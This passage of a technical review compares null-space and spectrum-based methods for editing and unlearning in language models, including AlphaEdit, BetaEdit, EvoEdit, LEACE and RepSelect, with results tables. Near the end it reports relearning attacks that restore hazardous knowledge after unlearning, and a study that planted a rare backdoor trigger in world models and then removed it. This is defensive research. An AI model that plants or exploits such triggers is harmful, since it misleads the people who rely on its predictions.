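Fang and colleagues argue that the two terms in MEMIT's objective conflict, and that editors that favour the first gradually damage old knowledge. If Δ has no effect along any direction that K₀ uses, the leakage is zero and the second term is unnecessary. The unused directions are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero. For such an eigenvector u, uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = 0, so u is perpendicular to every preserved key.

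Because the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, AlphaEdit allows edits along every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below a cut-off τ (0.01 in the original experiments). If the columns of U are the permitted eigenvectors, P = UUᵀ is the projection onto the permitted space. AlphaEdit replaces Δ with ΔP and minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + γ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

The γ term limits the size of the update. The last term protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ. Setting the derivative to zero and using P² = P gives

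ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + γI)⁻¹.

The first edit of a single fact produces a fraction kᵀPk/(kᵀPk + γ) of the required change in output, where kᵀPk is the squared length of the permitted part of the key. With γ = 1, as in the original formula, the edit produces 80% of the change when this squared length is 4, but only 20% when it is 0.25. The cut-off therefore affects how well an edit works as well as how much it disturbs existing knowledge.

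### What the cut-off guarantees

Let cⱼ be the eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ for eigenvector uⱼ. The squared leakage of an AlphaEdit update is

‖ΔPK₀‖² = Σ cⱼ‖Δuⱼ‖² ≤ τ Σ ‖Δuⱼ‖² = τ‖ΔP‖²,

where both sums run over the permitted directions. So the squared leakage is at most the cut-off times the squared size of the update. If the matrix is an average over keys instead of a sum, the bound applies to the mean squared leakage.

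The size of the update matters as much as the cut-off, which is why protection increased the leakage for the fact at (4, 2) in the two-dimensional example. The only permitted direction has an eigenvalue of 10, and the edit needs an update with a squared size of 0.5, so the leakage is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

The bound also covers the sum of many updates. The squared size of the sum of 2,000 equal-sized updates is 2,000 times that of one update if they are all perpendicular to one another, and four million times if they all point the same way. Leakage therefore depends heavily on how much successive updates overlap.

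The meaning of an absolute cut-off depends on the scale of the matrix. Fang and colleagues write K₀K₀ᵀ as a sum over 100,000 keys, whereas MEMIT uses an average multiplied by 15,000. A cut-off of 0.01 is equivalent to 0.0000001 on the average if it is applied to the sum, and to about 0.0000007 if it is applied to MEMIT's scaled matrix.

These differences can determine whether editing is possible. Suppose 40 of 14,336 directions exceed the cut-off and the eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent of 1.2. If the keys had ten times the norm, about 1,860 directions would exceed the same cut-off. If the editor used the sum over 100,000 keys instead of the average, every direction would exceed it and no edit would be possible. Expressing the cut-off as a multiple of the average eigenvalue would remove this dependence on scale, but someone would still have to choose the multiple.

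### The original results

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, mostly with CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones, such as placing Lower Assam in Romania. *Efficacy* is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. *Generalisation* is the same percentage for paraphrased prompts. *Specificity* is the percentage of prompts about related but unedited subjects for which the correct answer remains more probable than the edit's false one. All three metrics compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model damaged enough to assign probabilities at random scores about 50%.

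| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on Llama, but on GPT-J its main advantage was in specificity. AlphaEdit still lowered specificity on Llama by almost 22 points. The leakage bound allows this because it covers only keys like those in K₀ and limits the change in one layer's output rather than in the model's final answer.

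The quality of the matrix estimate also seemed to matter. When Fang and colleagues computed the matrix from a tenth of the usual data, efficacy on Llama fell by less than four points, but specificity fell by about 12 points, to 56.1%.

### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits and often exceeded that of editors with no projection, such as MEMIT. This is possible because MEMIT penalises leakage directly in every direction, whereas AlphaEdit treats all permitted directions the same, whether their eigenvalues are near zero or just below the cut-off.

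Liu and colleagues also explain why protecting earlier edits helps preserve the model's original knowledge. Adding the keys of earlier edits to the matrix in the update formula (the *history term*) makes each new update avoid those keys. The updates then overlap less, so their sum is smaller. They prove that the history term makes the total change smaller, provided that no two updates have a negative inner product. By the leakage bound, a smaller total change lowers the limit on leakage.

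Other ways of shrinking the updates were less effective. Liu and colleagues tried doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000 and replacing the keys of earlier edits with random ones. Both somewhat reduced the total change to the weights but made the edits less successful.

Their own method, BetaEdit, keeps the projection and restores MEMIT's leakage penalty inside the permitted space. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it covers earlier edits. At step t, the protected matrix is

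C⁽ᵗ⁾ = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + Σ KᵢKᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over earlier edits. With a ridge strength λ₂, the update is

Δ = RKₜᵀP(λ₂I + (KₜKₜᵀ + C⁽ᵗ⁾)P)⁻¹.

P keeps only the eigenvectors of C⁽ᵗ⁾ with eigenvalues below 0.02. The next table gives efficacy on CounterFact with one fact per update. Liu and colleagues added a history term to all three editors. They count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the most probable of all possible answers, so a ruined model scores 0% instead of 50%.

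| Model | Editor | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
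| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

When both methods had a history term, AlphaEdit failed sooner than MEMIT on Llama and Qwen but later on GPT-J. This suggests that part of AlphaEdit's advantage in other comparisons may come from its history term rather than its projection.

BetaEdit still did some damage. By the same strict standard, Llama's specificity fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell less, from 60.1% after 300 edits to 57.4% after 10,000.

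On Llama, removing either of BetaEdit's two additions, the leakage penalty or the projection that covers earlier edits, reduced efficacy to zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered efficacy by less than a point. Liu and colleagues also added the projection to MEMIT and two similar editors, and all three still worked after 10,000 edits.

BetaEdit does not solve how to choose the cut-off. As the formulas are written, the cut-off applies after λ₁ has multiplied K₀K₀ᵀ, so a larger λ₁ both strengthens the leakage penalty and increases the number of protected directions. On Llama, λ₁ values of 0 and 10 led to near-total failure after 5,000 edits, while 10,000 restricted the updates too much. This test cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of protecting more directions.

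The protected rank also grows with the number of edits, because each key with enough length outside the protected space adds a direction to it. By the last recomputation before the 10,000th edit, earlier edits could occupy up to 9,000 of Llama's 14,336 directions, or fewer if the keys overlap.

BetaEdit also depends on where in the prompt the edit takes its key. When Liu and colleagues took the key from the prompt's last word instead of the subject's name, efficacy on Llama fell from 54.7% after 300 edits to zero after 2,000, even with the history term. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap and the edits interfere.

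### Updating the protected space after every edit

In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had already proposed expanding the protected space as edits accumulate. AlphaEdit keeps its projection fixed and handles earlier edits with a penalty that grows with every edit, so later edits involve a greater trade-off between adding the new fact and preserving the old ones.

EvoEdit instead projects the latest batch of keys into the permitted space and computes the singular value decomposition of the result. It then updates the projection from P to P − QQᵀ, where the columns of Q are the left singular vectors with singular values above a cut-off. A batch of 100 facts can therefore add at most 100 protected directions. Because only the new keys are decomposed, this takes much less computation than decomposing the full second-moment matrix again.

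Lyu and colleagues prove that, with no cut-off, the protected space is exactly the span of all the preserved and edited keys. With a cut-off, they bound the error in the projection. The bound adds a term for each step, and this term is large when the last singular value kept and the first one discarded are close. After many steps the sum can easily exceed 1, which makes the bound uninformative, because two orthogonal projections never differ by more than 1 in the paper's norm.

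EvoEdit helped most on long sequences of edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, its efficacy was 99.7%, compared with 98.9% for AlphaEdit. After 10,000 edits, efficacy was 98.3% for EvoEdit and 66.8% for AlphaEdit, and specificity was 63.9% and 51.8%, respectively.

Lyu and colleagues also made 2,000 edits one at a time and then retested the first 100. The model's accuracy on those early facts fell by 53% under AlphaEdit and by 2% under EvoEdit. Much of AlphaEdit's decline therefore comes from failing to protect its own earlier edits, which a different cut-off on the original spectrum would not fix.

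### The reproduction study

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official AlphaEdit code on the original models. After 2,000 edits, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were all close to the published results. On Llama 3 8B, for example, they measured 99.3% efficacy, 93.4% generalisation and 69.0% specificity.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the published scores for the quality of generated text, and a fault in the text-generation code seemed to be part of the reason. With a different text generator, the unedited models scored close to the published baseline, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether the editing or the code was responsible. If it was the editing, it did serious damage that the probability scores do not show.

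They then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance on standard language tasks was mostly stable up to 3,000 edits, as in the original paper. Llama 3 8B declined on several tasks after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits, and its MMLU score fell from roughly 0.6 to near 0.1. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

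| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models also had generalisation and specificity scores between 46% and 52%, which is what random probabilities would produce. GPT-J's apparent recovery is hard to explain, since later edits should not restore thousands of facts that earlier ones wiped out. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. A fault in the 5,000-edit measurement seems more likely than a real recovery, at least for GPT-J, so the table is weak evidence for a sharp limit at 5,000 edits. The result for Llama 3 8B at 10,000 edits is more credible because it is close to the 66.8% that Lyu and colleagues found.

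AlphaEdit also worked much better on some newer models than on others. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B and 91.7% on Llama 3.2 1B, but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma's extra normalisation step after the feed-forward block rescales the edit, breaking an assumption of the method. They attribute the Phi-3 result to that model's different arrangement of weight matrices. But the unedited Phi-3 already had an efficacy score of 46.4% and gave Paris and Berlin almost equal probability in a test prompt. The problem may therefore be in how they loaded or evaluated the model, and the result is weak evidence about the projection.

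### Removing the projection

Yang and colleagues directly tested how much the projection contributes. In Llama 3 8B, the default cut-off protects a few dozen directions, well under 1% of the total, so the projection matrix is almost the identity matrix and leaves most updates nearly unchanged.

When they disabled the projection and changed nothing else, efficacy, generalisation and specificity barely changed over most of the range of γ. They conclude that AlphaEdit's stability comes mainly from the penalty on update size. With γ at 0.00001, updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing continued, and performance collapsed. At 0.0001 the updates had large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded.

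Once the penalty is strong enough to prevent a collapse, its exact strength matters much less. Between γ = 0.001 and γ = 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama and 1.6 points on Qwen2.5 7B.

Yang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the projection does have a small effect. On Llama with γ = 0.001, AlphaEdit's specificity was 75.0%. A version of their own method with a uniform size penalty and no projection scored 72.2%, with nearly the same efficacy and generalisation. If the two set-ups were otherwise identical, the projection raised specificity by almost three points.

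When Yang and colleagues lowered the cut-off to protect more directions, unrelated facts were better preserved but edits became less successful. This trade-off followed a monotone curve with no obvious corner for a selection rule to pick. Their explanation is that the newly protected directions also carry information needed for the edit. Their method, FisherEdit, replaces the projection with a graded penalty on each weight, and it scored slightly above this curve.

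### How far the tests agree

The 2026 tests all show that AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate and its protection is limited. Both Liu et al. and Yang et al. also find that keeping the total change to the weights small is essential. This fits the leakage bound, which grows with the square of the update's size.

Yang and colleagues protected more directions from the general text sample, while Liu and colleagues protected the keys of earlier edits, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether more projection helps. Yang and colleagues also ran a much shorter test, with about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, or roughly ten updates to the weights. Liu and colleagues made up to 10,000 separate updates, which gave small errors far more opportunity to accumulate, so projection could matter there even if it makes little difference over ten updates.

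Two of the original results are hard to reconcile with a projection that does almost nothing. Fang and colleagues found that adding their projection to three other editors improved editing scores by 28% on average. Those editors may have benefited more because they lacked some of AlphaEdit's other safeguards. The 12-point fall in specificity when the projection was estimated from a tenth of the data is harder to explain. If removing the projection completely has little effect, estimating it from less data should have little effect too. The matrix might have been a sum instead of an average, so that less data also lowered its eigenvalues and reduced the protected rank. Even then, the loss should not exceed the loss from removing the projection.

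This evidence does not support a cutoff of 0.01 or 0.02 as a good general choice. At that level, the projection protects few directions in Llama, and the known alternatives on the same curve improve specificity but reduce the number of successful edits. For long sequences of edits, there is stronger evidence for protecting the keys of earlier edits, which adds protected directions as editing proceeds and does not require finding a boundary in the original spectrum.

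### The same problem in image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion pass a numerical embedding of each word in the prompt through weight matrices that control the picture. To erase an artist's style, an editing method can change these matrices so that the artist's name has the same effect as a neutral word. The method also needs a *retain set*, a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same.

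SPEED, a concept-erasure method from 2025, restricts the edit to the null space of the retain set. As the set grows, its embeddings span more dimensions and leave fewer for the edit. The embeddings in early versions of Stable Diffusion have 768 coordinates, so 768 linearly independent embeddings leave no null space. SPEED therefore keeps only the concepts in the retain set that the erasure would affect most, so choosing what to protect partly replaces choosing a cut-off.

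The alternative is to protect only the leading directions of the retain set and accept some damage. Let the columns of E be the retained embeddings, and let σ₁, σ₂, and so on be its singular values. If a closed-form eraser leaves the first r left singular directions untouched, then

‖ΔE‖ ≤ σᵣ₊₁‖Δ‖.

The damage to retained concepts is at most the first discarded singular value times the size of the change. This is the AlphaEdit bound with the cut-off replaced by the largest discarded value, so it is at least as tight. The two bounds correspond because the squared singular values of E are the eigenvalues of EEᵀ. The bound still does not limit the size of the change, which may grow as r increases.

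Some erasers handle the overlap by subtracting the retained span from the span they want to erase and deleting only the remainder. This protects the retained directions completely, but it can leave the concept readable. In the French and German example, the direction to erase is (1, 0). If (1, 1) must be retained, subtracting the overlap leaves (0.5, −0.5). Deleting that direction sends the French activations to (6, 6) and (−2, −2), and the German ones to (2, 2) and (−6, −6). The class means still differ, and a linear regression can explain 20% of the variance in the language label. It could explain 100% before the deletion, and would explain none if (1, 0) were deleted instead.

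## What the spectrum predicts about collateral damage

The activation covariance determines exactly how far an eraser moves the activations. How much worse the model becomes also depends on how strongly later layers respond to each direction.

### How far an eraser moves the activations

Let Σ be the activation covariance, and let x be an activation with the mean subtracted. Projecting out a unit direction u subtracts (uᵀx)u from x. The squared length of that change is (uᵀx)², and its average over inputs is uᵀΣu, the variance along u. If u is an eigenvector of Σ, this variance is its eigenvalue. When several perpendicular directions are removed, the average squared length of the change is the sum of their variances.

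Removing the same number of directions can therefore remove very different amounts of variance. Suppose the spectrum of a 4,096-dimensional representation follows a power law with an exponent of 1.2, which is within the measured range. Deleting the first eigenvector removes 21.5% of the total variance, while deleting the last removes 0.001%. Deleting a random direction removes 0.024% on average.

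An eraser cannot choose its direction freely, because it has to send the cross-covariance s to zero. For a single label, it can do so by subtracting a multiple of s:

x → x − (bᵀx)s, where bᵀs = 1.

The mean squared change is ‖s‖² bᵀΣb. The orthogonal eraser uses b = s/‖s‖², so it costs

sᵀΣs/‖s‖².

LEACE uses the b that minimises the cost. At the minimum, Σb is proportional to s, so b = Σ⁻¹s/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s) and the cost is

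‖s‖²/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s).

The collateral damage from orthogonal deletion and from LEACE is in each case a weighted mean of the eigenvalues, where each weight is the squared cosine between s and an eigenvector. The mean is arithmetic for orthogonal deletion and harmonic for LEACE. The harmonic mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and small eigenvalues dominate it. LEACE therefore does little damage whenever a reasonable part of s lies along low-variance directions.

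Suppose Σ = diag(100, 1), so the two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and s points along (1, 1). Orthogonal deletion causes a mean squared change of 101/2 = 50.5, half of the total variance. LEACE causes a change of 2/1.01, or about 1.98. The concept shifts both coordinates equally, but the first also has a lot of unrelated variation. Orthogonal deletion subtracts the average of the two coordinates from each, and that average is mostly unrelated variation. LEACE instead subtracts about 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂ from each, which depends almost entirely on the second coordinate.

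The next table gives the costs for other directions with the same covariance. The removal rank is one in every row.

| Concept direction s | Orthogonal deletion | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 100 |
| (10, 1) | 99.0 | 50.5 |
| (1, 1) | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| (1, 10) | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

LEACE has no advantage over orthogonal deletion when s is an eigenvector, and it cannot avoid collateral damage if that eigenvector has high variance. In the power-law example, if s has equal components along all 4,096 eigenvectors, orthogonal deletion does about 11 times as much collateral damage as LEACE. This difference probably explains much of why SAL damaged language models more than LEACE did at the same removal rank.

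### Variance and sensitivity

To predict the change in the model's loss, expand the loss to second order in the activation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives. Deleting u changes the loss on one input by approximately

−(uᵀx)(uᵀg) + ½(uᵀx)² uᵀHu.

The first term averages to zero if the activation feeds only into weight matrices that training has already optimised. Shrinking every activation slightly along u has the same effect as a small change to those weights, and at a minimum of the training loss such a change has no first-order effect. If the curvature uᵀHu is also unrelated to the size of uᵀx, the average damage is

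½ (uᵀΣu)(uᵀHu),

with H now averaged over inputs. The first factor is the variance along u, and the second is the model's *sensitivity* to it.

A direction with a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.0001 adds 0.005 to the loss when deleted. A direction with a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.2 adds 0.1, twenty times as much. In the extreme case, the next weight matrix maps a high-variance direction to zero, so deleting it does no harm. The expansion is only accurate for small changes, so it is least reliable for the leading eigenvectors, whose deletion changes the activations most.

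The LEACE map is optimal under any weighting of the directions, so it also minimises this second-order estimate, provided the average curvature is not negative in any direction. But the spectrum alone is not enough to calculate the estimated damage, which is ½ sᵀHs/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s).

For a weight edit, the relevant variance is that of the layer's inputs and the relevant sensitivity is that of its outputs. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use only the input side, since they treat a change in any output direction as equally harmful. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, derive an update that uses both. Let G be the gradient of the forgetting objective with respect to the weights. The update that forgets the most for a given estimated harm to other text is proportional to

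Σ_g⁻¹ G Σ_a⁻¹,

where Σ_a is the covariance of the layer's inputs on the text to preserve and Σ_g is the covariance of the loss gradients at its outputs, which serves as an estimate of sensitivity.

They tested approximations to this formula on three models and five unlearning datasets, which covered both knowledge (such as biological hazards) and tendencies (such as sycophancy). In 14 of the 15 combinations, reducing the update along the leading directions of both the inputs and the output gradients worked better than doing so for either alone. This is good evidence that sensitivity provides information that activation variance does not. FisherEdit's small advantage over AlphaEdit's cut-off also supports this.

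Choosing directions by the loss's sensitivity instead of activation size can also change how many are needed. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* compares the two methods in four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the attention output layers, capturing 95% of the activations' mean squared length took 9.5% of the dimensions on average, while capturing 95% of the squared loss gradients took 16.2%. In the feed-forward layers the order reversed, at 6.3% and 4.7%. The paper uses the activation-based directions, partly because they take up less space in the attention layers and need no gradients. It has no unlearning results for the gradient-based ones. A smaller protected subspace leaves more room for the edit but may not contain the directions the model needs.

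Sensitivity estimates can also be unreliable. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, argue that individual weights serve many concepts at once, so a weight's estimated importance does not separate unwanted knowledge from the rest. They instead use the leading eigenvectors of (1 − β)C_f − βC_r, where C_f and C_r are the second-moment matrices of a layer's outputs on the text to forget and the text to retain, and the user sets β. If β is 0.5, a direction with a mean square of 10 on the forget text and 9 on the retain text scores 0.5, while a direction with mean squares of 2 and 0.1 scores 0.95. The second direction ranks higher even though its mean square on the forget text is only a fifth as large.

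In tests on fictional author profiles, this method usually came closer than two methods based on weight importance to matching a model never trained on the profiles. The advantage was large with one forgetting objective and small with another. The method also penalises changes along the leading directions of the retain text, so the results do not isolate the effect of how it orders directions.

### Low-variance directions and lasting removal

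*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that low-variance directions matter for removal that is meant to last. It tracked the feed-forward activations of Llama 3.1 8B during unlearning and then during further training that brought some of the knowledge back. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed activations along the leading eigenvectors of their covariance, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the lower-variance eigenvectors were smaller but lasted better.

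The paper explains both patterns with a linear approximation of training. The approximation predicts that further training reverses a fraction 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If further training reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The approximation also implies that ordinary unlearning changes low-variance directions slowly, so a method has to target them.

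The paper's method, minor component unlearning, projects out the mean direction and the top K − 1 eigenvectors before computing the forgetting loss. An ablation test changed only the directions projected out, replacing these with either the next K eigenvectors or K random directions. All versions also used CIR, an existing filter that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. K was 32 for cybersecurity and 8 for biology.

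| Directions projected out of the loss | Cyber, after unlearning | Cyber, after further training | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Mean and leading eigenvectors | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Next K eigenvectors | 19.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| Random | 19.9% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

Unlearning lasted better when a projection excluded the leading directions from the loss. In cybersecurity, accuracy after further training was 5.6 points lower with the projection. This is a better measure than the one the paper emphasises, which is how much accuracy rose during that training (5.7 points with the projection and 17.0 without it). Half of the difference between those rises is due to the model without the projection starting lower, at below-chance accuracy.

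The benefit also depended on CIR. With CIR, minor component unlearning lowered the final accuracy on these two subjects by 3.3 to 8.1 points, depending on the forgetting loss, compared with 0.7 to 3.8 points without CIR.

The exact value of K mattered little beyond the first few directions. In cybersecurity, final accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.3% for every K from 2 to 32. In biology, it was 36.7% at K = 2, worse than with no projection, and between 24.2% and 26.4% from K = 4 upwards. A spectrum of centred activations also omits the mean direction. In biology, final accuracy rose from 26.4% to 35.4% when the method did not treat the mean separately.

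These experiments provide little evidence about collateral damage, because scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed between 64.4% and 65.2% whichever directions the loss excluded. Low-variance directions do seem to affect whether the model can recall facts, since changing mainly those directions was enough to bring accuracy close to chance.

### Unlearning in one band of the spectrum

Sondej and colleagues tested low-variance directions more directly by restricting the weight change to one band of the spectrum at a time. They ordered directions by the singular values of the forgetting gradient, whose top 50 directions overlap by 65% with the top 50 eigenvectors of the activations. They kept collateral damage roughly equal by limiting how much the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could change.

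Changes in the lower bands reduced the probability of the unwanted answers more, and less of that probability came back after further training. One exception was Qwen3.5 9B with text about animal abuse, where changes in the higher bands seemed to remove more at first but didn't last as well.

They explain this by saying that low-variance directions are specific to the text the model should forget, while high-variance directions are shared with other text. Their measurements in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B do not fit this explanation well. The table orders directions by their variance on the biology text the model should forget.

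| Directions | Share of forget-text variance | Share of retain-text variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

The ratio is highest for the leading directions, so they are the most specific to the forget text. But each of the top ten also carries about 13 times as much retain-text variance as a direction in the last group. A change of a given size therefore does more damage along the leading directions than along the last group.

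The number of directions in a band matters too. Suppose a change of size a along a direction contributes ag to forgetting and causes a²v of damage, where v is the retain-text variance. For a fixed total damage, the most forgetting a band can achieve is proportional to the square root of its sum of g²/v. If g² is proportional to the forget-text variance, that sum is roughly the number of directions multiplied by the ratio in the table. The sum is 43 for the top ten directions and about 350 for directions 101 to 300, because the lower band has many more directions, even though each is less useful.

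This complicates the band experiment, because the bands were not equally wide. The lowest band included every direction after the 1,024th, which for Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations is three times as many directions as all the other bands combined. The lowest band's success could reflect its width as well as its low variance.

Another result from Sondej and colleagues shows that low-variance directions can matter a great deal to the rest of the model. RepSelect, the full method, reduces each update along the leading directions, so it works mostly in the others. Under the standard limit on changes to Wikipedia predictions, it barely affected MMLU. When they relaxed the limit thirtyfold, RepSelect lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 71.3% to 49.4%. The score stayed between 68% and 72% with the comparison methods, even though their changes looked equally harmful on Wikipedia text. MMLU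 covers 57 subjects, so forgetting biology can explain only part of the drop.

It also matters which text the spectrum is computed from. Sondej and colleagues reduced each component in proportion to the squared singular values. Values from the retain text worked better than values from the forget text on three of the five datasets, for all three models. For Qwen3.5 9B and facts about famous people, the probability of the unwanted answers after further training was 23.8% with the retain-text values and 37.5% with the forget-text values. The difference on the other two datasets was at most 0.8 points.

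*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for image models that penalises each change outside the forget set's leading directions in proportion to the direction's squared singular value. It computes these values from the forget set, so the penalty measures damage to retained images accurately only if the forget and retained sets have similar spectra.

### Choosing the protected rank by a share of energy

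*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning* protects the directions used by harmless security questions and changes the weights only in the remaining space. It protects enough eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix to cover a fixed share of the *energy*, which is the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. With a 95% share, at most 5% of the mean squared length of the sampled activations lies in directions the edit can affect.

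The paper tests shares of 90%, 95% and 99% with two methods, one that trains the weight change and one that computes it from a formula. The table shows the settings with the largest effects.

| Model and method | Test | Unedited | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, formula | Hazardous questions | 41.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| | MMLU | 57.1% | 49.6% | 54.6% | 56.5% |
| Granite 4.2 3B, formula | Hazardous questions | 38.4% | 28.7% | 31.5% | 36.0% |
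| | MMLU | 52.4% | 35.0% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Granite 4.2 3B, trained | Hazardous questions | 38.4% | 28.5% | 28.1% | 33.3% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 43.3% |

On Granite, MMLU fell by 1.6 to 2 points for each point of forgetting at every share. Raising the share from 90% to 99% therefore reduced both forgetting and damage but did not clearly improve the trade-off. One likely reason is that the protected directions came from security questions, while MMLU tests many other subjects. The formula also uses the energy rule to choose how many hazardous directions to delete, so the comparison between shares does not isolate the effect of the protected rank.

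The edited models still answered at least 99.4% of the harmless security questions. But this test only records whether a model answers or refuses, so it would miss answers that had become less accurate.

The rank that a fixed share gives also depends on the number of prompts. At 95%, the protected subspace took up 4.0% of the residual stream's dimensions when estimated from 10 prompts, 16.0% from 100 and 26.6% from 500. The paper takes this slow growth to mean that harmless questions share a limited set of directions. But the rank was still rising at 500 prompts, so collecting more data will increase the number of protected directions even if the share stays at 95%.

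*ADE* (He and Zhang, 2026) applies an energy rule to world models, networks that predict how a simulated robot will move. The method protects 99% of the energy of the data to keep. In one set of tests, He and Zhang planted a rare trigger that made the model predict reversed motion or a false reward. On one robot, they tried nine combinations of energy share and ridge penalty strength. All nine eliminated the reversed motion and reduced the false reward from about 97 to at most 0.05. The trigger lay mostly outside the directions that ordinary data uses, which may be why the exact share mattered little. The method also dampens unusual directions gradually, so the energy rule alone does not explain its success.

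In the other tests, the unwanted data came from robots with twice the normal mass or a tenth of the normal friction. Their movements use the same directions as those of ordinary robots. On two of these six tasks, a null-space editor that He and Zhang used for comparison left the weights unchanged. Their own method had to rely mainly on other steps, such as recalibrating the model's predictions. An energy share calculated only from the data to keep cannot show this overlap in advance.

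### Controls matched for rank and variance

Deleting the same number of random directions, as in the concept-scrubbing experiments, controls for rank but not for the variance removed. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the 32 random directions carry on average under 1% of the variance of the 4,096-dimensional outputs, while the leading eigenvectors carry most of it. The random condition gave almost the same results as no projection, as expected when so little variance is removed. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of choosing the leading directions from that of removing a lot of variance.

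A better control matches the size of the change under both orthogonal deletion and LEACE. It expresses the concept direction as a combination of eigenvectors and randomly flips the signs of the coefficients. The variance along a direction depends only on the squares of these coefficients, so it stays the same, as does the size of the change under either method. In the two-dimensional example, flipping one sign turns (1, 1) into (1, −1), and the sizes remain 50.5 for orthogonal deletion and 1.98 for LEACE. For a concept with several directions, applying the same flips to all of them preserves the rank and both sizes. If deleting the concept directions still does more damage than deleting the flipped ones, the difference comes from the model's sensitivity and not from the size of the change.

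This control fails when the concept direction is close to a single eigenvector, because flipping signs gives back almost the same direction. It also cannot match the variance of the top K eigenvectors, since no other set of K directions has as much. The best alternative is to match the variance with a larger number of random directions. In the power-law example, about 880 random directions carry as much variance as the first eigenvector. That control has a much higher rank, so it should supplement the usual equal-rank control.

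## How inverse problems choose a truncation level

In an *inverse problem*, the goal is to infer an unknown cause from noisy measurements of its effects, such as a sharp photograph from a blurred one. In the linear case, the measurements are b = Ax + e, where x is the unknown, A is a known matrix and e is noise. Solving for x often involves truncating a spectrum that has no gap, and researchers have developed explicit rules for choosing where to truncate it.

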